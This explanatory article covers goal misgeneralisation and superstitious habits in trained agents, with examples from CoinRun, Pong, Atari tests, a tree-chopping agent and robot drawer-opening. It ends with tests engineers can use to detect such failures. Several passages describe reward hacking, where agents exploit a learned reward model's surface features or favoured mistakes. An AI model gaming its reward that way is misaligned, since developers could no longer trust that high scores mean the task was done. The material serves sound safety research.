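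A habit can also cause harm when the cue that triggers it appears in the wrong place. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations, not from reward, to pull a book from a shelf. It had to pull horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls usually came with a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the top book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of attempts, and in 84% after the experimenters rebalanced the demonstrations. A missing cue can also cause harm. If a warehouse robot turns only when it sees a yellow floor line, and has always reached for the box after turning, it may fail to reach for the box in a warehouse without lines.

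Finally, a habit can displace an action that the new conditions require. A robot that turns while a box is sliding off the shelf will be too late to catch it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show how this can happen in a simulated grid, where an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing, but a monster that ran into a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. Each training attempt lasted 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly all of them, so collecting shields made sense.

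In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent that had trained on 200-step attempts. Collecting shields was useful in training and became a useless habit only once the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step attempts was enough to prevent this behaviour.

A dense reward might make displacement more likely by leading the agent along one route so reliably that it never learns another. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) proposed to test this in a maze by blocking the best route once the learner knew it. They expected both agents and children to take longer to find a new route if rewards placed along the old one had guided them. In their early data, which came only from children aged four to six, dense rewards made the children explore less, but the children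 coped just as well with the blocked route.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on changed conditions concern wrong goals rather than useless movements. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the video game *CoinRun* in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The player starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, so it was sparse and came from a fixed rule. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. In the tests, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

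An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the success rate alone is misleading. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version of the test, the agent's reward hardly changed.

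The remedy required surprisingly little change to the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agents missed it far less often. In Shah's version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough.

A learned reward may need more counterexamples. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti designed a task in which an agent had to cross a grid with lava to reach a goal. The goal had a 90% chance of being in its usual place in the training data, but could be elsewhere in the tests. With the standard method of learning a reward from comparisons, the average return in the tests was 3.51. Choosing the comparisons more carefully raised it to 7.21, so the training data apparently contained counterexamples that the standard method didn't use well. The *CoinRun* agents had an easier job, because they trained on the true reward and had about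 2,000 altered levels to learn from.

Langosco's other experiments show that an agent's learned goal can be hard to guess. One agent trained in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests where keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still made detours to collect keys it could not use.

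### Telling a habit from a wrong goal

A habit is a particular movement or phrase, whereas a goal is a result that an agent reaches by different means in different situations. To test which one the warehouse robot has learned, the engineers could start it a quarter turn away from its usual position. If it still makes a full circle and ends up facing the wrong way, the turn looks like a habit. If it turns just far enough to face the aisle, it seems to be aiming for that view.

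Langosco and colleagues propose a formal version of this test. It compares two explanations for a route through a grid. One is an agent heading for some square. The other is a "device", a fixed rule that chooses each move from what is directly ahead. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | route) = P(route | agent) / [P(route | agent) + P(route | device)]

Researchers tested this on artificial routes by calculating the probability that an agent had produced each one. The probability was 0.9999 for routes that led to the goal's old position instead of its new one, and 0.07 for routes that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, but engineers can apply the same idea informally by changing the starting point and the obstacles.

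Even a clear goal can be hard to describe. In training, every *CoinRun* level ended in a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall or just running right. When Langosco and colleagues let an agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. But the network that estimated future reward, which serves as the policy's baseline, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, so the policy and the baseline had learned different proxies for the coin.

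Some cases are borderline, such as one in which a large language model learned from examples in its prompt, with no reward. Shah and colleagues showed the model ten worked algebra problems, each with exactly two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. It then handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" The researchers describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, though "habit" fits just as well. Their definition requires only that the behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the model represent one internally.

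If the robot turns because of chance, the turn reveals little about its goals. The turn is stronger evidence of a wrong goal if the scorer rewards it, because the robot has trained for something other than deliveries. The engineers could check by making turning compete with delivering, for example with a time limit too short for both. A robot that keeps turning and misses the deadline may have a wrong goal or just a rigid habit, but one that finds a quicker way to get the view it got from turning is more likely to be pursuing a goal.

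A robot that makes no superstitious movements could still have learned the wrong goal, as the *CoinRun* agents did.

An agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm if it is more capable. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent planning with a biased reward model could do more harm if it became better at predicting the results of its actions.

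### The opponent's paddle

An agent can also rely on the wrong cue while every movement it makes is useful. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports this in the table-tennis video game *Pong*, where the reward was the game's score, which is sparse and not learned. The agents' choices follow a readable decision tree, and the tree for *Pong* relied on the height of the opponent's paddle while largely ignoring the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996.

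When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agents did no better than random play. Ordinary neural-network agents failed too, even though saliency maps had suggested that they used the ball and both paddles. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found the same reliance on the opponent in a separate version of *Pong*, where agents could reach a perfect average score of 21.

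These agents were not superstitious, since moving the paddle did return the ball, but they made a similar mistake by relying on the opponent, whose movements were only correlated with the ball's. Removing the opponent from the agent's inputs during training fixed this, and the agent could then play both versions of the game. Delfosse and colleagues mention, only as an observation, that a hand-written dense reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also worked. That reward directed the agent to the ball, which a learned reward would do only if its training data had separated the ball from the opponent.

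Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the test to 17 Atari games, again with the games' own scores as reward. Most of their changes should have made the games easier or no harder, so a harder task could not explain a lower score. The table shows average scores, excluding the top and bottom quarters, for agents trained with two common algorithms, PPO and IMPALA.

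| Game | Change | PPO before | PPO after | IMPALA before | IMPALA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| *Kangaroo* | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| *Freeway* | All cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| *Freeway* | All cars stopped at the edge | 31 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| *Boxing* | Player's character coloured red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |

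About 130 people also took part, each playing one game for 10 to 15 minutes before the tests. They did better after the change in 13 of 15 games, slightly worse in one and noticeably worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

The *Pong* result is the most convincing, because the opponent stays in view and only its connection with the ball changes. The other results have several possible explanations. A *Boxing* agent may simply not recognise a red character as its own, which would be a failure of perception rather than a misplaced habit. In *Kangaroo*, a mother is meant to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, and agents tend to do that instead. Without monkeys, the agents lost their main source of points and failed to reach the joey or collect fruit. The two *Freeway* rows show that an agent can improve after one change and fail after a very similar one, so the result of one altered test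 is weak evidence about the result of another.

### Shifts that the agent causes

In all of these games, the experimenters changed the conditions. An agent can also change them itself, even if the warehouse stays the same. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more. Becoming good at chopping brought it into unfamiliar conditions. It then usually cleared all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing, although the reward was correct throughout.

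An agent can also leave the conditions in which its learned reward was accurate. Tien's simulated arm, for example, spun faster than anything in its reward model's data. Two papers on language models describe the same risk more generally. *DynaCF* (2026) warns that training a policy can amplify a reward model's preference for features such as length and formatting. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting such surface features the most common form of reward hacking.

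*CriticHack* (2026) describes a robot policy that was trained further to open a particular drawer, using Robometer, a learned model that scores attempts from camera images and an instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own signal for a completed task raised only the success rate. The problem also appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

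This can happen even when the model gives the highest scores to correct attempts. Suppose 80% of attempts get nowhere and score 0.1, 10% open the wrong drawer and score 0.7, and 10% succeed and score 0.9. The average is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.24

With a baseline of 0.24, opening the wrong drawer earns 0.46 more than expected, so the update strengthens it along with success. The mistake earns less than expected only once the average rises above 0.7. In practice, it also matters which outcomes a failure can replace. According to *CriticHack*, a failure spreads if it scores higher than those outcomes.

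Varying the warehouse would not reveal this kind of problem, since nothing outside the robot has changed. The engineers would need to sort its failures by type instead of recording only the success rate. They can start before training by scoring the initial policy's failures and looking for any that score far above the rest. During training, they can have people judge new attempts and check whether their judgments still agree with the learned score.

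### Which habits should worry a developer

Most habits are probably harmless. An extra word in a chatbot's answer is unlikely to injure anyone, although the creature words in OpenAI's models show that even a harmless habit can spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. The warehouse robot's turn is more worrying because it moves a heavy machine. A habit also deserves attention if it takes time when a quick response may matter, if it depends on a cue the developer doesn't control, or if the learned reward favours it. Yang and colleagues suspect that agents may become more prone to false cues as they get better at using a tool.

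The engineers can test for each of these problems by changing one condition at a time:

| Change | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Narrow the aisle | The robot hits the shelf while turning |
| Add a forklift where none is usual, or remove it | Turns appear in new places, or pick-ups fail |
| Let a box start to slip | The robot turns before it reaches for the box |
| Clear the aisle, so the task is easier | Success falls |
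| Run the robot for much longer than in training | The habit grows or replaces useful work |

Each test also needs a comparison with the turn blocked, in case the robot is simply bad at narrow aisles.

Changing the environment can also help correct a learned reward. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot had to learn a feature of the reward that depended on its distance from a laptop, which stood near a cup. None of the models trained on corrections to the robot's movements learned that only the laptop mattered. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right feature.

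It is hard to know what to vary because, as Shah and colleagues point out, many things never change during training and developers can't list them all. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict from an agent's training history which of two objects it will choose in a new environment. Such predictions might eventually narrow down what to vary. Until then, developers can train several policies or scorers and have the robot stop for a human when they disagree. This would catch habits that differ between training runs, such as those acquired by chance, but not a turn that every scorer had learned to reward from the same recordings.
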